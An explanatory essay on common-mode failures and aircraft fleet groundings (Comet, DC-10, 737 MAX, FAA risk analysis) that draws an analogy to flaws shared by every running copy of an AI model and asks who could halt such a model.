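# Flaws shared by every copy: aircraft groundings as a precedent for AI models

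## What is a common-mode failure, and what is a fleet grounding?

A common-mode failure occurs when several machines, or several parts that should back each other up, fail in the same way from one shared cause. A fleet grounding is an order or decision that stops every aircraft of a type from operating until a stated condition is met. Aviation authorities ground a fleet when they suspect that a flaw in one aircraft is present in all the others. The same suspicion can arise about an AI model, because developers typically run many copies of one model at once, each serving different people.

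When a tyre bursts on a stray piece of metal, mechanics change it and the rest of the fleet normally keeps flying. But a design flaw in a wing joint affects every aircraft with that joint, including brand-new ones.

The Martin 2-0-2, an American airliner of the 1940s, had such a joint. On 29 August 1948, one lost its left wing in a thunderstorm near Winona, Minnesota, and all 37 people aboard died. A second Martin 2-0-2 crossed the same area about an hour later, and a mechanic then noticed something out of line in its right wing. Part of the wing's front spar, a main load-bearing beam, had separated at the point matching the first break in the wrecked aircraft. Two days after the accident, inspectors found fatigue cracks in similar places on three more aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated American air accidents at the time, blamed the design of the fitting that attached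 the outer wing, although the storm had been violent enough to seem a sufficient explanation. *Northwest 421 wing structural failure in thunderstorm/crash NW of Winona MN* (Blanchard, 2023) quotes the board's report. The fitting concentrated stress, and every load lengthened the crack. The board thought the wing would have failed on a later flight anyway, unless someone had found the defect first.

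### Random and systematic failures

The standard vocabulary for this difference comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains its definitions for engineering students. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure is deterministically linked to a particular cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or a similar factor can remove it. Software faults are systematic. Replacing a part fixes a random failure, but it doesn't fix a systematic one if the new part is made to the same design.

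A systematic failure requires a mistake and a trigger. Someone makes the mistake at any stage from specification to maintenance, and it stays in the system, often undiscovered, without causing a failure until the trigger occurs. The trigger might be an unusual input, a particular date, a failed sensor or, as with the Martin's wing, enough accumulated load. The failure then recurs whenever the trigger does, until someone corrects the mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a system shown to be free of such faults under some conditions may still have them under others. They also point out that if the trigger occurs at random, the failures will look random too, even though the flaw behind them is always present.

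They also say that the failure rates manufacturers report mostly reflect random hardware failures, on the argument that good engineering has already dealt with the systematic ones. Users experience both kinds, so they often see higher failure rates.

A random failure in one copy can trigger a systematic failure that every copy is capable of. On 25 July 2000 a tyre on an Air France Concorde disintegrated during take-off, probably after running over a piece of metal. The damage punctured at least one fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed less than a minute and a half after the tyre burst. *Recommendations* (2022), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the destruction of a tyre as a simple event that may recur. It was not improbable on Concorde, and earlier cases had never caused a fuel fire. The crash showed that Concorde's design allowed this simple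 event to become a catastrophe that the crew had no means of stopping. BEA and its British counterpart therefore recommended suspending the certificates of airworthiness of all Concordes, and the remedies that followed included flexible linings for the fuel tanks as well as new tyres.

### Why an identical backup does not protect against a design flaw

The terminology for failures that strike several items is inconsistent. In Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, *common mode failure* (2014) requires both the same manner of failure and a single event or cause. A newer and more general entry, *common mode failures* (2024), requires only the same manner and allows the causes to differ. A third, *common cause failures* (2015), covers failures from a single cause among items that would otherwise be considered independent. The 2014 sense is the useful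 one for a fleet, because failures from a shared design flaw have both the same manner and the same cause.

Such failures matter most where safety rests on redundancy, the practice of installing two or more of something so that one can fail. Suppose a sensor fails by chance once in 1,000 demands. Two such sensors, failing independently, will both be out once in 1,000,000. Now suppose that both also contain the same design flaw, and that its trigger turns up once in 10,000 demands. When it does, both fail. If p is the chance of a random failure, q the chance of the trigger and n the number of identical sensors, the chance of losing all of them is roughly

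pⁿ + q

which for two sensors comes to about 101 in a million, some hundred times worse than the independent calculation promised. A third identical sensor shrinks the first term to one in a billion and leaves the second where it was. However many copies the designer adds, the result never falls below q.

Usually, no one knows q either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to judge digital control systems for reactors, states in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) that hidden design defects can survive the whole usual process of development, verification and testing. An unexpected stress or plant condition can then trigger them in all the redundant parts of a safety system. Apart from a few fairly simple designs, engineers cannot test digital systems fully or know all the ways they might fail, and traditional design analysis cannot predict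 how likely these shared failures are. The systems may all fail to respond, or they may all do something that nothing in the plant called for.

NRC staff list "identical copies of software" in a system's redundant parts among the conditions that leave it vulnerable. The classic answer is diversity, which means having the backup work differently. American rules require a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles. Only one of them has to use control rods. But two teams who write different programs from the same mistaken specification may both build in the mistake, and the NRC's list also includes identical requirements.

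The reasoning about evidence that applies to the reactor also applies to a fleet of aircraft. When the cause of a failure lies in the design, a failure in one copy is information about all of them. But a fleet is not a redundant system in quite the same sense. One airliner does not stand in for another in mid-flight, and the five Martins with damaged wings did not all fail at once.

### Type certificates, directives and groundings

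Aviation law rests on that reasoning. Under the US rules reproduced in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first approves a design. This type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines its structural strength, the mandatory limits on its upkeep, and any other data needed for comparison with later aircraft of the type. The FAA issues a type certificate once it finds that the design meets the applicable requirements and has no feature that makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The certificate also includes the operating limitations, according to the rule's text in CustomsMobile's *Type certificate*. Each aircraft then needs its own approval, which certifies that it conforms to the approved design and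 is in a condition for safe operation.

Conformity lets a regulator approve thousands of aircraft without testing each from scratch. It also means that any mistake in the drawings reaches every aircraft, so a fitting like the Martin's can crack even if it matches its drawing perfectly.

When such a mistake comes to light, the regulator's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order covering every aircraft (or engine, propeller or appliance) of the type. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and finds that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design, according to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*. The second finding distinguishes the wing joint from an ordinary burst tyre. Directives can prescribe inspections, limits on use or repairs, and each flight by an aircraft that does not comply is a separate violation.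 An owner who has already modified the part is still bound by the directive, but may propose another way to reach an acceptable level of safety. The holder of the type certificate must report defects and develop the design change, while owners and operators must carry it out, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

Most of these measures stop well short of a grounding. An inspection order can let the aircraft keep flying while mechanics look for the problem within a set time, and a restriction lets it keep flying under tighter limits. The FAA restricted the Lockheed Electra, a propeller airliner, in March 1960, after two of them had broken up in the air within six months. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, the agency cut the type's maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275, and five days later to 225. It also had operators switch off the autopilot until engineers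 could modify it. Meanwhile, Lockheed's engineers, with outside help, worked out that a damaged engine mount could let the propeller's wobble shake the wing apart.

A grounding prohibits aircraft from flying. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that stopped the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, is a good example because it is short and states its limits clearly. It prohibited US operators from flying the type anywhere, and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repair or testing. The prohibition would last until the FAA rescinded or modified it. The FAA based the order on similarities between two crashes that pointed to the "possibility of a shared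 cause", which it had not proven.

Groundings can take other legal forms. In 1954, after a second Comet jet airliner had broken up over the Mediterranean, the authorities withdrew the whole fleet's certificate of airworthiness, according to FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. An airline can also ground its own aircraft without waiting for a regulator. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* cites Ethiopian Airlines, which did this with its 737 MAX 8s, as an example of a company setting its own rules. A directive also grounds aircraft if it requires an inspection before their next flight. After an engine and its mounting tore away from an MD-11 during take-off, the FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected and, where necessary, corrected them. It then extended the bar to the related DC-10 and MD-10 models because it had decided they shared the unsafe condition, according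 to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*. A similar directive eventually replaced the 737 MAX grounding order and required corrective action before each existing US aircraft flew again, according to FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022).

Product recalls work quite differently from groundings. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report to Congress*, an American carmaker that recalls a model must notify the regulator and the owners, offer a free remedy, and report for six quarters how many vehicles have had it. But the repair depends on the owner bringing the vehicle in. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2021 figure showing that 69 percent of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 had been repaired, a completion rate that would be unacceptable for a grounding.

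### What copies of an AI model share

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are set by training and then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. To serve many users, the developer loads the same file onto many machines and runs them in parallel. Each running instance is a copy of the model, much as each aircraft is a copy of its type, but copies of one version have exactly the same weights, while no two airframes are perfectly identical. Copies within one product usually also share a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) and a set of safeguards, such as a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model can write its own system prompt and add its own filters, so one set of weights may run under thousands of different instructions.

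Copies of a model have identical weights, but they do not behave identically. Each gets its own input and its own context, meaning the earlier conversation and any documents the user has supplied. Some copies have tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, so a mistake that would only produce a bad sentence in one copy can delete a database in another. Answers to the same question can also differ because the model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software is commonly designed to pick one at random according to those probabilities.

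Systematic failures in AI models can look random. A chip or a server can fail at random, but weights do not wear out. If the flaw is in what the model has learned, loading a fresh copy does not fix it, so the failure is systematic by the IEC 61508 definition. Random sampling can still make the flaw appear only occasionally. Suppose it spoils one answer in 10,000 to a certain kind of question. A user who gets a bad answer, asks again and gets a good one will reasonably dismiss the first as bad luck. Across ten million such questions, the same flaw produces about a thousand bad answers.

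Having a second copy of a model check the first one's work is also redundancy with identical parts. The second copy may notice something the first missed if it has different instructions or a fresh context, but neither copy will catch what both failed to learn in training. The comparison with aviation is weaker for repairs. A developer can't replace a faulty part of a model's weights the way a mechanic replaces a faulty fitting, and retraining the model to remove one flaw may introduce another.

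Concorde's tyres had burst before without starting a fuel fire. How much does a safe record prove when every copy had the same weakness? It also matters whether copies of a model fail together or one after another, with time for somebody to act in between. In 2019 a statute let the FAA stop every 737 MAX in American airspace within a day. Who could do that to an AI model, particularly one whose weights anybody can download? If someone did, what would it cost the people who depend on it, and who would pay?

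## How did one flaw come to threaten every Comet, DC-10 and 737 MAX?

All three airliners had met the safety rules of their day before they carried passengers, and the Comet had exceeded them. Their accidents had different causes. Metal fatigue burst the Comet's cabin, a maintenance shortcut cracked an engine mounting on the DC-10, and flight-control software on the 737 MAX reacted to a faulty sensor. In each case, competent people had reasons to think the fleet was safe, and some still thought so after the first accident.

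### The Comet: a cabin that wore out too soon

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, with as light a structure as possible. The air in its cabin therefore pushed outwards on the skin at 8¼ pounds per square inch, a working pressure that engineers called P and that was about 50 percent higher than usual. This load built up on each climb and fell on each descent. Metal that can bear a steady load can break from fatigue if the load is applied and removed often enough.

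De Havilland knew it was going beyond previous experience. British rules required a cabin to be designed for twice its operating pressure, but the company designed for two and a half times that pressure and tested sections of cabin to twice. It believed that a cabin that came through this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue at operating pressure, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The Air Registration Board, which advised the minister on airworthiness certificates, believed this too.

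Expert opinion began to shift in 1952. In the summer of 1953 de Havilland retested the front section of cabin from its earlier tests, raising it to working pressure about 16,000 more times. The skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles, including some 2,000 earlier ones. The margin looked ample because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made many more than 800.

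On 10 January 1954 a Comet registered G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba at about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people aboard. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), which operated it, stopped its Comet passenger services the next day. The minister left the certificate of airworthiness in force, so the airline imposed this first grounding itself.

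A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then listed possible causes of the aircraft's destruction. The committee considered fatigue, mainly in the wing, because cracks had recently appeared in the wing of a test aircraft. It also considered a burst cabin, but there it was concerned about the window panels, since the 18,000 cycles seemed to have shown that the structure around them was sound. Fire still seemed the most likely cause. Engineers made many modifications, including steel plates to contain a broken turbine blade, although no engine of that type had ever lost a blade.

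Most of the wreckage still lay on the seabed. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that nobody had found a definite cause but the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a second advisory body, was a little more uneasy because another Comet had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and it could not rule out a common cause. It still saw no justification for restrictions. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, after about ten weeks.

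Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY broke up near Naples as it climbed towards 35,000 feet, killing all 21 people aboard. It had made only 900 pressurised flights. BOAC immediately grounded its Comets again, and within days the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate. By then Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours.

The Comet first returned to service with modifications based on guesses about what had caused the accident. Modifications can only address causes that somebody has thought of, and the best test evidence available had led the committee away from the right one. The court of inquiry blamed nobody for the decision to resume flights, pointing out that no country routinely grounded an aircraft type over one unexplained accident.

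After Naples, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre at Farnborough, took over the investigation. The two aircraft had failed at about the same stage of the climb, and the modifications made since January seemed to rule out many of the other possible causes. On 18 April the RAE's director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin to see how many flights it could withstand.

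His engineers took G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, and built a tank around its fuselage. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure difference reached P, then released the pressure and repeated the cycle, while flexing the wings to imitate gusts. Water barely compresses, so a failure would be mild enough to repair and study, whereas a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the rig could reproduce the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes. After 1,830 simulated flights, which brought the aircraft's total to 3,060, the cabin split open from the corner of a window.

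Strain gauges then showed why. At working pressure, the stress at the edge of the skin near a window corner was probably above 40,000 pounds per square inch, in a metal that breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland's calculated figure of 28,000 was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it did not strictly contradict the measurement, but cracks start where the stress is highest. In August searchers received a piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof from an Italian fishing boat. It contained two small windows for radio aerials, and the first fracture had run through their corners. Experts found signs of fatigue there, at the edge of a bolt hole.

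| Cabin | Pressure cycles at failure | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY | 900 | In flight near Naples, April 1954 |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | In flight near Elba, January 1954 |
| G-ALYU | 3,060 | In the RAE's water tank, 1954 |
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 | In the company's fatigue test, 1953 |

The spread in lifespan among the three aircraft is normal. Sheets of nominally the same gauge vary in thickness, and rivet holes differ. At high stress, the longest-lived of a set of "identical" structures may last nine or more times as long as the shortest-lived. But the test section lasted twenty times as long as the Naples aircraft.

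De Havilland's strength tests had changed the test cabin. At 2P the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, though too little for anyone to see. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, so the next application of P put less tension on it than on the same spots in a new cabin. Metalworkers call this cold-working, and it can improve resistance to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through it, because routine proving tests went only to 1⅓P. The company had therefore measured the fatigue life of a cabin that was stronger at the window corners than any it had sold.

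De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the specimen's life. He thought 18,000 cycles was enough to allow for that, and the court considered this reasonable given what people knew then. The court also called the effect only a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead at the end of the test section, close to the windows, may also have altered the stresses around them. According to the FAA, a British rule of 1956 requires manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

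Walter Tye, an expert witness and the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully persuaded that fatigue was the cause. He argued that if 3,000 flights was a fair estimate of a Comet's average life, two failures at around 1,000 were improbable, but he could not suggest another cause. The court had no hesitation in finding that fatigue caused the Elba crash. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover, and the court said only that the same cause was "at least possible" there. No Comet carried airline passengers for another four years, until a new version, the Comet 4, entered service.

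### The DC-10: a cargo door and an engine mounting

Two dangerous weaknesses in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined wide-body, came to light in the 1970s. The one that was more clearly a design flaw did not lead to a comparable grounding.

In 1972 a DC-10 lost its rear cargo door in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The hold lost its pressure almost instantly while the passenger cabin above was still full of air, and the vents between them were too small to even out the difference. The air in the cabin pushed down on the floor, and all the flight control cables ran underneath it. This time the crew kept enough control to land at Detroit, and nobody died.

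American investigators recommended changing the lock so that the outside handle could not close unless the pins had fully engaged. They also recommended protecting the floor. Neither change became a legal requirement, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. FAA staff had started on an airworthiness directive, but Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that the agency's administrator spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, and the two agreed that the problem did not call for anything so far-reaching. Instead, the manufacturer would send airlines service bulletins, which recommend work but do not require it.

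On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris with the same door not properly locked. The door flew off about ten minutes later, the crew lost control, and 346 people died. The aircraft's flight controls were apparently redundant, but a floor collapse could disable them together, a common-mode failure within a single aircraft. The Accidents Investigation Branch's *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008) states that all of these risks had been evident since Windsor and that no effective correction had followed.

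The accident that did ground the DC-10 began with maintenance work. As American Airlines Flight 191 took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979, its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing tore away. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed 31 seconds after liftoff, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground.

Eight weeks earlier, mechanics had removed that engine and pylon to replace some bearings. The manufacturer's instructions were to remove the engine first and then the pylon. An engine change on a DC-10 took around 24 hours, so American Airlines had devised a way to save time by lowering both as one unit on a forklift truck. The pylon alone weighed about 1,865 pounds. With the engine attached, the load was more than 13,000 pounds, its centre of gravity was some nine feet in front of the mounting, and the clearances at the joint were tiny. A small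 slip by the forklift driver, or even a slow leak in the truck's hydraulics, could crack the pylon by pressing it against the wing fitting. Investigators found a dent in the pylon that matched the shape of the fitting, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Shortcut to destruction*.

Continental Airlines had devised a similar procedure and had twice cracked the same part, in December 1978 and February 1979. It blamed both cracks on mechanics' errors and repaired the damage. McDonnell Douglas approved the repair and mentioned the first case in a circular to airlines, without describing how the damage had happened. American Airlines' pylon engineers never saw the circular. No rule required anyone to tell the FAA, and nobody did. This account comes from the US accident investigators' *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (NTSB, 1979), which faults McDonnell Douglas for not asking, after the second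 case, whether the procedure itself was the problem.

A DC-10 should have survived the loss of an engine on take-off, but this one crashed because the engine's pylon cut hydraulic lines as it tore away from the left wing. The fluid in those lines held out the slats, panels that extend from the front of a wing to give it more lift at low speed. The DC-10 had no mechanical lock to keep them extended, so when the fluid drained, the airflow pushed the left wing's outer slats back in. This raised the speed below which that wing would stall, or lose much of its lift, to 159 knots.

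The crew could not have known this. The lost engine's generator had powered the captain's instruments, the warning that the slats disagreed, and the only motor that shook the control column before a stall. Neither of the aircraft's two stall-warning computers received information about the slats on the opposite wing. The pilots had reached 172 knots, which was fast enough to avoid a stall. They then slowed down, as the airline's procedure for an engine failure required, and at 159 knots the left wing stalled. In simulators, pilots who held their speed could keep the aircraft flying.

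McDonnell Douglas had never analysed what would happen if a pylon came off. It had designed the pylon, like the wing, to withstand every load it could foresee, and it treated the loss of either as something that must not happen. The NTSB accepted this reasoning for the wing, because no aircraft can fly without one, so further analysis would be pointless. But an aircraft can fly without a pylon, and pylons had come off before. The certification had still followed the rules, which did not require a manufacturer to consider several malfunctions caused by one very improbable failure.

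So the design was only partly to blame. The cracks came from a maintenance procedure, and only aircraft that had undergone it were likely to have them. Mechanics had removed and refitted many other DC-10 pylons without damage, and a third airline had found its own way of handling the engine and pylon together without incident. But the design made the joint easy to damage, and every DC-10, cracked or not, had slats and warnings that the loss of a pylon could disable.

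Inspections after the crash found nine more cracked mountings, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. The agency had at first opposed a grounding, and an association of airline passengers had gone to court to seek one, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. On 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate because the design might not meet the legal requirements for certification. This grounded all 138 DC-10s at US airlines. A separate emergency rule, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40*, barred every other DC-10 from US airspace. Britain also suspended its own certificates, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1979).

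The FAA reinstated the certificate on 13 July, after 37 days. Its directives dealt with the design as well as the cracks. Each aircraft needed stall warnings that took account of the slats on both wings before it could fly again. Later orders required a second column shaker and required mechanics to remove the engine and pylon separately.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor, and pilots as the backup

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and made it less stable in some extreme situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. When the sensor's reading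 was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

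The safety case therefore depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it in time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, names faulty assumptions about pilots' responses among the causes of both crashes. Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In a test scenario during development, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, long enough for the outcome to count as catastrophic. An airline crew on a routine flight would presumably be less prepared than a test pilot.

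Airline crews also did not know that MCAS existed, even though they were the backup if it failed. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it removed references to the system from their documentation. It also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

Certification took five years and included 297 test flights, some of which covered MCAS. The FAA said it had been directly involved in the system's safety review. But the danger arose when a false reading was combined with a crew who did not know what was moving the stabiliser, and flight tests of a working system by informed pilots were unlikely to reveal this.

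On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left and right sensors giving readings 20 degrees apart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than two dozen times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, reports that a different crew had similar trouble with the same aircraft the day before. They trimmed it by hand, left the autopilot off and landed safely. Mechanics then serviced the aircraft, tested it and declared it ready. Pilots could evidently serve as the backup some of the time, which made it easier to attribute the accident to the crew or to maintenance.

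The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after this crash, although it soon had its own risk analysis. On 7 November it ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals to warn that a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and to direct crews to existing procedures. The fleet kept flying while Boeing began work on a software change.

The order was tested on 10 March 2019, when a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 gave false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. This time the pilots followed the checklist and cut the electric power to the stabiliser, which also disabled MCAS. They then had to move the stabiliser by hand. They had not reduced thrust after take-off, and the aircraft was accelerating to between 450 and 500 knots. At such speeds, air forces on the tail can make the manual wheel almost impossible to turn. The pilots switched the electric power back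 on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The throttle setting made things worse, but a procedure that works only below a certain speed is a weak defence for a confused and busy crew.

The two crashes killed 346 people, by coincidence the same number as the DC-10 crash near Paris. Regulators abroad began grounding the MAX almost immediately after the second, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. More than 370 MAXs existed worldwide at the time. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020.

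Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were seriously flawed. The NTSB had reached a milder version of the same conclusion about the DC-10 forty years earlier.

### What the three cases share

In each case, the engineers had considered the failure that led to the grounding, or one very like it, and had a reason for setting it aside. De Havilland relied on its 18,000 test cycles, McDonnell Douglas expected the pylon to be as dependable as a wing, and Boeing counted on pilots to respond correctly. Each reason applied to the whole type, so when it proved wrong, it was wrong for every aircraft, including those that had flown without trouble.

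Each flaw also gave some warning, which people tended to read as a fault of one aircraft or one crew. Continental blamed its mechanics for two cracked pylons in three months. Lion Air's engineers cleared an aircraft to fly, although the software on any other MAX would have responded to a bad sensor in the same way. BOAC did ground its whole Comet fleet after the first loss of 1954, but the committee appointed afterwards fixed the wrong things.

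The cases differ in which aircraft were in danger, and when. Every Comet moved closer to failure with each flight. The number of flights only roughly predicted which would fail first, because the Naples aircraft broke up at 900 cycles while G-ALYU flew 1,230 and survived another 1,830 in the test tank. With the DC-10, inspectors could check maintenance records to see which aircraft had undergone the forklift procedure, and could look for the crack. A DC-10 with sound pylons still had the weak slats and warnings, but it was unlikely to need better ones soon.

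The flaw was in software that every MAX carried, and the trigger was a sensor failure that could happen to any MAX on any flight. Both of the aircraft that crashed were nearly new, so singling out aircraft by age would not have helped much. Inspection would not have helped much either, because a mechanic could find and replace a bad sensor, but an aircraft with two good sensors had the same flaw and would show no sign of it until one of them failed.

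## How is a grounding decided, and how is it lifted?

When a regulator suspects a shared flaw after one accident, it has to judge how likely another accident is before a fix arrives, and whether a measure short of grounding would be enough until then. The FAA's reasoning about the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash is unusually easy to follow because Congress later published the form on which agency staff recorded it.

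### The December 2018 estimate

FAA staff completed their analysis on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the crash. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when a false sensor reading set off MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. They estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. They put the expected deaths at 2,920.9, or about 190 per accident, including five people on the ground for every 100 on board. The House Transportation Committee (2020) printed the form containing these estimates in a hearing record.

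According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the prediction already included the expected benefit of the FAA's one countermeasure, its 7 November order telling crews how to handle repeated nose-down commands.

Published accounts disagree about how long the FAA expected the fleet to last. The committee's staff give 30 years, citing the form and an FAA briefing. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45, and The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives 30 to 40. The staff were closest to the analysis, so 30 years is the best-supported figure. Over that period, the predicted fatal crashes would average about one every two years, or one every three years if the lifetime was 45 years.

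The Columbian reports that the FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when the predicted risk exceeds 0.02, and 15.4 is 770 times that threshold. Yet the staff also wrote on the form that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until Boeing's changes reached the aircraft.

The two statements are compatible because they cover different periods. A rough calculation (not the FAA's own) puts the chance of a crash before the expected fix at only about 2.5 percent. If 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years have 15.4 crashes, that is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and a fleet of around 400 would fly about 230 aircraft-years in the seven months before then.

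That figure depends heavily on the share of crews assumed to fail. If ten in 100 failed instead of one, the expected number of crashes before July would be about 0.25. If half failed, it would be more than one. Together with the total of 15.4 crashes, the one-in-100 assumption also implies that the staff expected roughly 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet and were relying on pilots to survive all but 15 of them.

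The flight record allows a rough check of the estimate. At the rate those figures imply, the 300 or so MAXs in service between the two crashes should have had about one false activation, and they had one, on the Ethiopian aircraft. The estimate for sensors therefore looks reasonable, as far as a single event can show. The estimate for crews looks much less reasonable. Three crews are known to have faced the problem and two of them crashed, which would be extremely unlikely if the true failure rate were one in 100. However, both Lion Air crews flew before the FAA sent out its warning, so only the Ethiopian flight tested the assumption as the staff had framed it.

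### What was random about it

The FAA called the calculation on the form the Random Transport Airplane Risk Analysis. It belongs to a family of FAA methods called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which distinguishes between parts that fail at a constant rate and parts that wear out. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that a part that wears out is more likely to fail as it ages. The Comet's cabin would be an example. "Random" refers to the constant-rate case, in which a new aircraft is as likely to have the failure tomorrow as an old one.

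The word suits the sensor but not the flaw in MCAS, which was systematic, though its trigger was random. An analyst can still reasonably predict how often such a failure will occur by counting triggers, but the word can make the whole chain look like a series of independent chance events.

This matters most for the crews. MAX crews had the same manuals and checklist, and the same ignorance of how MCAS worked, so one in 100 shouldn't be taken to mean a few weak or unlucky pilots. If the checklist was hard to carry out at high speed, it was hard for all of them. The pilots were the backup, so the backup also had a common-mode failure.

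### The FAA's defence, and its critics

The FAA denies that it saw a forecast of 15 crashes and did nothing. In written answers to the House Transportation Committee, it called TARAM one tool among several. It said it would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting immediately, and that it had acted immediately in this case. It had issued its emergency directive and decided to require a design change before the analysis was finished. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, told CNBC that the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal (2019). Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

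This defence is reasonable up to a point. Regulators routinely issue directives for conditions that would eventually kill people if left uncorrected, and they can't ground every affected type while they wait for a fix. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. He said that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

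So the defence depends on how pilots would respond, and the FAA did not have the best evidence about that. Its guidance expected pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing's test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator, but the company could find no record of having told the FAA. The agency also made the crews' task a little harder by removing the name MCAS from its draft directive, which left them to recognise the effects of a system that none of their documents named. It thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency, and wanted them to concentrate on recognising the runaway stabiliser instead of troubleshooting the software.

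The other weak input was the expected date of the fix. In late November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks. By the time of the analysis, the FAA expected it in July 2019. The finished version reached airlines in November 2020, after a much wider review than anyone had planned. A risk that is tolerable for seven months may not be tolerable for 23. The fleet also grew between the two crashes, as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, bringing the total to 387.

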